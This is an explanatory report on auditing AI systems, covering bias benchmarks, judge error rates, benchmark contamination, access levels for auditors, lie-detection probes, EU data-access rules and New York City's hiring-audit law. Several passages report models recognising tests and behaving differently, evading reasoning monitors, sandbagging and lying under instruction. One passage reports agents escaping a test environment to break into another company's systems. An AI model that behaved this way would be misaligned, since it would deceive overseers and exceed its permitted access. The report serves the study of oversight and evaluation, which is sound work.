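The models that Parrish and colleagues tested on BBQ often fell back on stereotypes when the passage did not contain the answer. When the passage did contain the answer, the models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if that answer fitted the stereotype. Newer models do far better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 report on the model's safety tests, gave an accuracy of nearly 100% on the short passages and about 91% on the longer ones, though Anthropic ran this evaluation itself. With scores this high, BBQ can no longer reveal much about differences between leading models.

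### AILuminate, a broad harm benchmark

AILuminate covers many more harms. MLCommons, an industry consortium whose members include AI developers, created it to test whether chatbots give unacceptable replies to prompts in 12 categories. These include violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate, privacy, and specialised advice, such as health or legal advice. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) describe the first full version. The official test has about 12,000 secret prompts, and developers can practise on a similar set. Other language models judge the replies.

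MLCommons gives a chatbot one of five grades based on its share of unacceptable replies. "Excellent" requires a share below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 failures in 12,000 prompts. The other grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference based on two smaller, openly available models. A chatbot is "very good" if it fails less than half as often as the reference, and "poor" if it fails more than three times as often. "Good" therefore means roughly as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough for a particular use.

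In the first results, from December 2024, no system was rated "excellent". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was rated "very good", OpenAI's GPT-4o "good", and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, "poor". Developers have since released much stronger models, so these grades are a poor guide to current products. The test also uses single prompts, so it would miss a chatbot that produces harmful responses only after long persuasion.

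Using a model as the judge can distort the results, especially when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If a chatbot gives 10 harmful replies in 1,000, the judge will flag about 29 replies. If another chatbot gives 20, the judge will flag about 38, which is only about 30% more even though the number of harmful replies has doubled.

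An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false alarm rate from the share of replies flagged, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. For the first chatbot, this gives (2.9% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or about 1%, which matches the true rate. To estimate the error rates, people must check a sample of replies, including some that the judge passed. The correction can still fail if the judge makes more mistakes on some groups' dialects than on others, so the auditor should check the error rates for each dialect separately.

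### Construct validity

A benchmark can be scored without error and still not measure what its user needs to know. BBQ, for example, directly tests whether a model uses stereotypes to answer short reading questions, but an employer who wants to know whether the model will screen résumés fairly needs different evidence.

Many fairness benchmarks assume that a fair model treats every group alike. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that this is sometimes wrong. For example, US law on the military draft applies to men but not to women, so a model that gives men and women the same answer about it is wrong. The researchers wrote a benchmark of about 16,000 questions in eight scenarios, some about facts and others about values, and tested ten models. They measured both whether each model distinguished between groups when it should and whether it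 did so when it should not.

Models with nearly perfect scores on existing fairness benchmarks did much worse on these questions, and some methods of reducing bias made the results worse. Training a model to ignore group differences can therefore improve its score on one fairness test while making it less fair or accurate elsewhere. The questions about values are more open to dispute than those about law, since people disagree about when different treatment is right.

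Some harms need more than one kind of measurement. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses misinformation as an example. A benchmark can show whether a model's statements are false, but it takes experiments with people to find out whether they believe the statements, and research on the platforms where the statements appear to find out how they spread. The paper cites a review which found that, by the end of 2023, less than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

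A benchmark that measures the right thing may be good enough for one purpose but not another. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes between using a score to decide which of two models is better and using it to decide whether a model is safe to release. When researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The old test ranked the models well but was a poor guide to how often they would be right, which is what regulators usually need to know.

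### Leaked items and the measurement trap

A model may also do well on a benchmark because it has seen the test. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, including published benchmarks. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems and none of ten recent ones. The samples are small, but the result suggests that GPT-4 had memorised the older solutions.

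Developers can inflate scores even when no test data has leaked. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare two anonymous models' replies and vote for the better one. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model there and published only the best score. If all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would have put that score about two standard errors above their true level.

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975, is now usually summarised as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco apply it to AI in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). They argue that regulators treat benchmarks as outside checks, although developers use the same benchmarks to guide their work and compete with each other. Scores then rise without a matching improvement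 in safety, and replacing the benchmark only restarts the process.

They propose three remedies:

- Overseers should regularly review whether a measure still captures what matters, and should include independent researchers and affected people in the review. A platform that measures only user engagement, for instance, may miss that its system is promoting divisive content.
- They should use several measures that limit one another. For a hiring tool, these could be accuracy, equal selection rates, and stable performance across different sets of applicants. A single combined score would conceal the trade-offs.
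- They should study why measures fail. Warning signs include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading systems that become hard to tell apart, and scores that improve while real outcomes do not. Every major benchmark should expire unless someone shows that it still works.

The expiry rule is the most practical of these because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep using an old test. Changing the items makes it harder to follow progress over time, but running the old and new tests side by side for a while would reduce that problem.

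A model normally changes between tests, when a developer trains it on a test's items or similar ones, or uses the scores to choose between versions. The speed of a benchmark's decay therefore depends on what developers can see. The essay goes too far when it describes this decay as inevitable and says that models adapt while someone is evaluating them. Companies have tried to do well on NIST's tests for years, and the tests still reveal large gaps, probably in part because the photographs are secret. The companies that reduced their gaps were also trying to score well, but the easiest way to do well on unseen faces is to build better software.

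### Models that recognise a test

Keeping a test set secret does not prevent a language model from recognising that it is being tested, and a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology compares this risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over.

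OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Auditors therefore cannot assume a model is unaware of a test just because it never mentions it.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and developers can test for that. For the 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic weakened the internal signals that the model seemed to use to recognise artificial situations. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggests that its ordinary test results were somewhat too favourable, although interfering with a model's internals can also have side effects.

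An auditor with only black-box access cannot run that experiment but can still disguise the test, for instance by putting BBQ's questions into ordinary emails or customer records. If a model relies on stereotypes more often in the disguised version, its original score was probably misleading, though the change of format could also have made the questions harder.

### Public design and private items

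Truong and colleagues propose that benchmark makers keep a test's items secret, including the questions and answer key, but publish its design. The design includes what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Developers then cannot train on the exact questions, while outsiders can still judge whether the test makes sense.

The researchers' model is the SAT, the US college admission test. Its owner, the College Board, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They compare it with four AI benchmarks:

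| Benchmark | Items | Design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's face recognition tests | Secret | Published protocols and detailed results | Outsiders cannot inspect the photographs |
| SEAL, from the company Scale AI | Secret | General method published | Scale AI also sells training data to developers |
| Chatbot Arena | New prompts from users | Mostly public | Companies can test many versions and publish the best |
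| HELM, from Stanford University | Mostly public | Fully documented | Models may have seen the items |

Developers give NIST their software, and NIST tests it on its own computers, an advantage that chatbot auditors usually lack. An auditor who tests a chatbot through the developer's website or programming interface has to send the developer every question. The developer can record the questions and use them in training, so a secret test may stay secret only until its first use. Truong and colleagues therefore recommend replacing items regularly and limiting how often anyone can run them.

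Critics of secret tests object that outsiders cannot find wrong answers in the key, notice that the questions cover some groups poorly, or confirm that a model failed for the reason given. Outsiders also have to trust that the benchmark's owner has not favoured a client. This danger is greatest with a company like Scale AI, whose training data may resemble its test questions even if nobody intends to cheat. By contrast, companies and other researchers could obtain the *Gender Shades* portraits and examine the errors themselves.

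Publishing the design does not fully answer this objection, because a sound design can still produce bad items. Benchmark owners could let independent reviewers inspect the current items under a confidentiality agreement, and could publish each set after retiring it. Anyone could then check the old items and results, but only after developers and regulators had relied on them.

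## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

An auditor who suspects that a model has memorised test items, or that it behaves differently during tests, often wants to examine its training data and internal workings. Companies tend to resist, citing trade secrets and the privacy of people in their data. These concerns have some basis even with black-box access, where an auditor can only send queries and see the outputs. Researchers have extracted training data from models and worked out features of their design this way, as Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026).

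Outside investigators can have limited access even after a serious incident. In 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigators were three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could examine only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

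### The case against black-box audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs will miss important problems. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a failure that only an unusual phrase triggers. A developer who knows what is in a discrimination test can also correct the outputs on the test cases without fixing the system's biased reasoning.

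An auditor with only black-box access also can't tell which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot refuses an abusive request, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the reply. The difference matters if another company later uses the same model without the filter.

With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's parameters to calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and so find failures much more efficiently than by trial and error. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training, so the auditor can use it to test whether the developer removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

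A third tool is to look for a piece of information inside the model. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. A black-box auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. A white-box auditor can train a program to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program cannot do so, the model is less likely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. (The evidence is not conclusive, because a better program might have found the information.)

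Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have outside-the-box information, such as documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, could explain the bias in the health care algorithm only because they knew its developer had trained it to predict costs.

Companies can allow much of this access and still protect their secrets. They can let auditors run analyses remotely without copying the model, or develop tests on a mock version that the company then runs on the real one. They can also host auditors in a secure room, as nuclear facilities host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already work under, would add legal protection. These measures weaken the trade-secret objection, but nobody yet has a standard remote interface that is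 both flexible enough for a thorough audit and secure against someone reconstructing the model from the results.

Cen and Alur agree that some audits need deeper access, but point out that black-box access carries fewer risks and works for any kind of model. They do not settle which audits need more than black-box access.

### An experiment with three audit tasks

Goyal and colleagues tested this by varying access to the audited model, the number of queries, and computing power together. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job in place of a person, using a given set of resources. They then measured how well it did on cases it had not seen.

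A neural network processes an input in successive layers. A black-box auditor cannot see the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. The researchers began with the output alone, then added the raw score or word probabilities behind it, and then hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They measured computing power by the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the probe.

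| | Estimating a fairness gap | Checking that answers are genuine | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 language models |
| Shallowest access | Yes-or-no prediction | Yes-or-no prediction | Text of the reply |
| Deepest access | Three hidden layers | Three hidden layers | Hidden layers at six depths |
| Range of queries | 4–100 for each estimate | 1–1,400 for each model | 100–3,000 for each model |
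| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

### Why a fairness gap needs samples

The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The researchers trained each classifier on its own artificial dataset, which contained five facts about each imaginary person, including group membership. To give the probe a wide range of cases, they rewarded some classifiers for having a large gap and penalised others for it.

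For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from the fewest queries to the most cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while deeper access to the model cut it by only 1 to 3. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates, and access to hidden layers added little.

The reason is that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. A black-box auditor already sees the outputs, so the main uncertainty is whether the people in the sample are typical of their groups. Take the invented hiring tool from earlier, which selected 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants. If an auditor tests 50 people from each group, the standard error of the gap is

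√(0.50 × 0.50/50 + 0.38 × 0.62/50) ≈ 0.10

That is 10 percentage points, almost as large as the 12-point gap. With 5,000 people from each group, it falls to 1 point. Seeing the tool's internal calculations for the first 100 people would help a little, for instance by showing which decisions were close, but it would reveal little about the people the auditor had not tested.

In practice, access and data are not always separate. An auditor with a full copy of a model can run it as often as the budget allows, so deeper access can allow more queries. The auditor would still need realistic applicant data to run through the model.

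Larger probes also cut the error, by 0.02 to 0.10 depending on the number of queries. This finding is less useful to ordinary auditors because the probe had to learn from examples how to calculate the gap from a list of people and predictions, whereas an auditor can subtract one average from the other with almost no computing power.

### Checking whether answers are genuine

In the second task, a simulated developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The probe took the query and the reported response as input and classified whether the response matched the query.

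The researchers measured success in this task and the next by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose a detector gives three false answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two genuine answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The false answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one genuine answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a detector that scores every bad case above every good one gets 1.

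When the probe had access only to yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. A "yes" does not show what input produced it, so the probe could detect a false answer only if it could already predict the model's response. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by a further 0.06, and the first hidden layer by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer is closest to the input and probably keeps details that later layers discard.

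More queries improved detection up to about 100 per model, mainly when the probe also had access to the model's internals. Larger probes rarely helped. These figures depend on how carefully the simulated developer chose its substitutes. When the deception was cruder, the raw score alone was enough to detect it almost perfectly.

### Detecting lies

The third task used real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, whose names give their size in billions of parameters. Users asked the models whether simple statements were true, such as whether Bishkek is the name of a city. Separate instructions, which were not part of the probe's input, told the models either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly.

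These are the average AUROC scores across the four models for the largest probe:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe given access to one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe given no hidden layers and 30 times as many transcripts. Access to more layers added very little, so a company could give auditors most of the benefit without giving them access to the whole model. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035.

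The models differ in ways the averages don't show. For Mistral, 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers gave a better result (0.88) than 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer (0.85). For Qwen, the 100 transcripts with one hidden layer did better (0.98, against 0.88). A rule on access that suits one model may therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. In these tests, models falsely denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, deliberately chose a wrong answer to one, or misdescribed their own character. With all the data and the deepest access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies to 0.67 on new ones. For Llama and Mistral, the probes detected deliberately wrong choices no better than chance. More transcripts often worsened performance on new kinds of lies,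 and deeper access sometimes did too.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes learned signs specific to the lies they were trained on. The models' internal activity may have partly reflected the instruction to deceive, which would be absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor should therefore not treat a lie detector's high score as evidence that it will catch lies in general.

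Even a good lie detector may produce mostly false alarms if lies are rare, as may the language models that judge benchmark replies when what they look for is rare. AUROC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common lies are.

### How far the results apply

The experiment supports Casper and colleagues on two tasks but not on the fairness gap, where extra queries helped more than deeper access. It did not test the value of documentation and training data, or some of their main reasons for wanting white-box access, such as fine-tuning a model or searching efficiently for rare failures.

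Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers and artificial data, so the exact figures may not carry over to a commercial hiring tool. The third used large models but tested only one audit question, on transcripts from an existing benchmark. The results are also lower bounds, because a better method might achieve more with the same resources. Access to hidden layers helped only a little in the fairness task, perhaps partly because the probe used them poorly. Some of the smallest probes had layers only one or two units wide.

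The method also requires knowing the correct answers in advance, which real auditors rarely do. To train the probe for the second task, the researchers needed about 1,050 models whose responses they already knew to be genuine or false. They intend the method for researchers, who could use it to advise regulators on what to demand for each kind of audit. On present evidence, someone negotiating a test of selection rates should ask for more queries and realistic applicants before asking for access to hidden layers.

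### Making sure the evidence is representative

In any audit that relies on a company's cooperation, the company could supply answers or records that do not represent how its system normally behaves. It could do this by accident, for example if staff export an incomplete set of records or give the auditor a newer version of the model than the one customers use.

Auditors can reduce the risk by choosing the sample themselves and not revealing in advance which cases they will check. They can also compare some of the company's answers with evidence from another source, such as an ordinary customer account or people who received the decisions. If the two differ by more than chance would produce, the company should have to explain why.

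A random check can be small and still catch widespread problems. If 5% of a company's records are wrong, an auditor who verifies 60 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the auditor needs to verify about 300 for the same chance.

The auditor should also confirm that the audited version is the one in use. A developer could record a digital fingerprint of the model, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor with access to the live system could then check that the codes match. A black-box auditor can repeat some queries later through an ordinary account, but this is a weaker check because a language model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. The auditor should state in the report which evidence they verified and which they took on trust. The journalists, for example, took much of Amsterdam's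 data on trust.

### Legal risks for researchers

Auditing a system through an ordinary account can break the company's terms of service, which may forbid automated queries, invented identities or attempts to provoke harmful replies. The company can close the account and end the study. Some companies have used anti-hacking laws or civil suits to stop auditors from collecting data, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). Even a weak legal threat may deter a university researcher or a small newsroom that cannot afford a lawyer.

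*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect researchers from legal action if they test its system in good faith and in the public interest, and follow established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts for such testing. The most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved that judgment for themselves.

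Safe harbours would make black-box audits less risky for researchers but would not give them any internal data, and a company could refuse to offer one. In the 2021 proposal that Stanford HAI describes, Deborah Raji wanted regulators to obtain data for certified auditors. Raji suggested the US Federal Trade Commission because it already had legal powers to get information from companies.

### Data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

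The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the largest online services. Their research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, and these include discrimination (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Act imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for breaches (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

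Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two ways to request data from companies. They have been able to request publicly accessible data since 2023, but could request non-public data only from October 2025, when the EU launched an application portal, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026). To get non-public data, researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they meet the conditions and then sends the company a formal request. They must show that the data are necessary and proportionate for their research, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, which handles requests to companies based in Ireland, such as TikTok. The company can then ask for changes to the request, and the dispute may go to mediation.

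One team applied for data on the day the portal opened and waited until 19 February 2026 for a reply. The regulator rejected the application on five of seven counts, including proof of the team's independence from commercial interests and its data security arrangements, as the team recounts in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained any data, according to a Commission official who told Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, that the process was improving. The Commission and national regulators had met the companies the day before to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

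Some of the delay may occur because the procedure is new, but the rules are also part of the problem. Researchers must justify their need for particular data before they know what a company holds. Companies must publish inventories of their data, but the rules do not specify which categories they must share. Funding is another obstacle. According to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), researchers need data to win grants, but they also need grants to pay for the long application process.

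The older route for public data has problems too. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), researchers report long delays and unexplained rejections, and platforms have justified refusals by reading the law narrowly. The data platforms provide can also differ from what ordinary users see, so auditors need to compare the two before drawing conclusions about users' experience.

Enforcement has begun to have some effect. On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026).

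In August the Commission extended the stricter rules to ChatGPT, the first generative AI service they cover, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission classed it as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI's deadline to comply as January 2027. Researchers could then seek internal data on ChatGPT's risks through Article 40. The Act does not give them the same right for an employer's screening software or a hospital's algorithm, because these are neither online platforms nor search engines.

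## What New York City's bias audit law produced

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 required employers to have their hiring software audited for bias and to publish the results, but it gave outsiders no right to data. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), New York was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

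### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rule, it does so only if the employer:

- relies on the software's output alone,
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or
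- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

The law can therefore cover a tool at one employer but not at another. For example, an employer that gives a résumé score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each needs an audit. An employer that weights all three equally does not, unless it lets the score overrule the other criteria.

The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers screening at any stage, not just the final decision. The law does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply. It applies only to jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city and to remote jobs attached to such an office. An employer that buys a tool from a vendor is still responsible for the audit, though the vendor may arrange one.

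### What an audit must contain

An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use it, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor normally pays the auditor, and the city does not treat this as a conflict of interest. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

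The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The calculations do not cover age or disability. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's size and selection rate. The employer then posts a summary on its website, including the number of people whose race or sex was unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the law does not require the employer to provide one.

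Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that published such a result would have complied with the law and could keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. Penalties apply only to failures to audit, publish or notify. They are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without an audit is a separate violation.

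### How the law measures scoring tools

Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer choose a cut-off. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the sample's median.

This makes it possible to audit a tool without knowing any employer's cut-off, but few employers interview exactly half of their applicants. Take an invented tool that scores 500 men and 500 women, for an employer that interviews the top 10%:

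| | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Scored in the top 10% | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 0.43 |

The published audit would show perfect equality, even though men are more than twice as likely to get an interview. The measure can also exaggerate a disparity, for instance if an employer rejects only the lowest scorers and the groups differ mainly in the middle. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) recommends that auditors measure disparities at every point in the range of scores.

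### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues investigated whether a job applicant could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites for up to 30 minutes. Across 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Only 11 employers had published both. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results are weak evidence about employers of shop or warehouse staff.

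The students often gave up after clicking through more than 15 pages. Employers had put the documents in footers, menus and FAQs, often among unrelated legal notices. Writing to the employers produced two reports the searches had missed.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer for which no audit was found might not use a hiring tool, or might use one outside the law's definition. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden its report somewhere obscure, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether the absence of an audit is a violation. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, but 6% if 300 did.

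After removing duplicates, the researchers had 13 reports with 386 impact ratios. They reported that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, but they counted only nine below 0.8, which would make the share nearly 98%. Employers had used the 2% rule to omit about 20% of the ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

These good results may partly reflect which employers chose to publish. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began. It did not reply when the researchers asked about this, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

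### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. The audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, but not all such software scores or ranks people, so this is not an estimate of how many companies needed an audit.

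At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Most of the apparent conflict with the earlier study comes from the method of counting. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits with any low ratio. A full audit can report 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If nine in every 386 ratios are low and they are spread at random, 1 − (377/386)^23, or about 42%, of full audits would have at least one.

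None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. Gerchick and colleagues also looked separately at each audit's comparisons by sex, by race and by the two combined, and found a low ratio in 23% of them. In 41% of those, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The others showed no clear pattern.

Chance probably explains some of the low ratios, because many groups are small. In another of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise the ratio to 0.90.

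Auditors also calculated impact ratios in different ways. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the group with the highest rate is the standard of comparison. Some auditors had chosen a different group as the standard, for example by ignoring groups below the 2% limit.

### Missing, pooled and invented data

Most of the audits (83%) lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data. The city does not let auditors infer these traits from names or addresses. This avoids labelling errors, but auditors must leave applicants whose race or sex is missing out of the ratios.

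To see how much the unlabelled applicants could affect the results, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest impact ratio each group could have had. They assumed that all the unlabelled applicants belonged to that group, and that the tool had selected all of them (for the highest ratio) or none of them (for the lowest). They kept the comparison group's selection rate the same.

The city's example of a selection tool shows how this works. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, a ratio of 0.84, and the audit leaves out another 250 people. Suppose that the race of all 250 is unknown:

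| Assumption about the 250 people | Possible impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the law does | 0.84 |
| 38 are Black, the same share as among the others | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| All are Black | 0.51 to 1.27 |

In the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing people came from one group, which is the most extreme assumption. The figure falls to 28% if the missing people had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else. Both figures assume the worst case for whom the tool selected, so neither estimates how many ratios were actually below 0.8.

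Auditors normally have to use records of real decisions, but may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers are not hiring for similar jobs. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. If an employer's tool selects 50% of its 500 male applicants and 30% of its 500 female applicants, the impact ratio is 0.6. Adding 4,500 men and 4,500 women from other employers, with both groups selected at a rate of 50%, raises the ratio to 0.96. Readers often could not tell how much of the data in a published audit came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that seemed to share some underlying results.

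An auditor can use test data if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit. The city has set no standards for test data and has not defined "statistically significant". About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used real records, and the source was unclear in the rest. One auditor used a random number generator to produce applicants' scores. With enough applicants, random scores will give every group a ratio close to 1, however biased the real tool is. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

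Some companies nonetheless made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

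### What auditors said in interviews

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and colleagues interviewed people in the audit industry. According to Gerchick and colleagues, the auditors said they had serious difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the law left so much open to interpretation that companies could choose favourable data or comply only in form.

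Wright and colleagues, who collaborated with Groves, also report from the interviews that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. Interviewees said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule.

Auditors see unpublished results that a search of websites would miss. But the auditors interviewed gave impressions rather than counts, and people who sell audits benefit if employers believe that tools often fail. The claim that clients withheld audits is the stronger of the two, because several auditors independently reported seeing it happen.

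Some employers did publish bad results, however. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in more than half of the audits they collected.

### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

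The department relied mainly on complaints from the public. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied.) Even a good complaints system would have missed many violations, because applicants who receive no notice rarely know that software has scored them.

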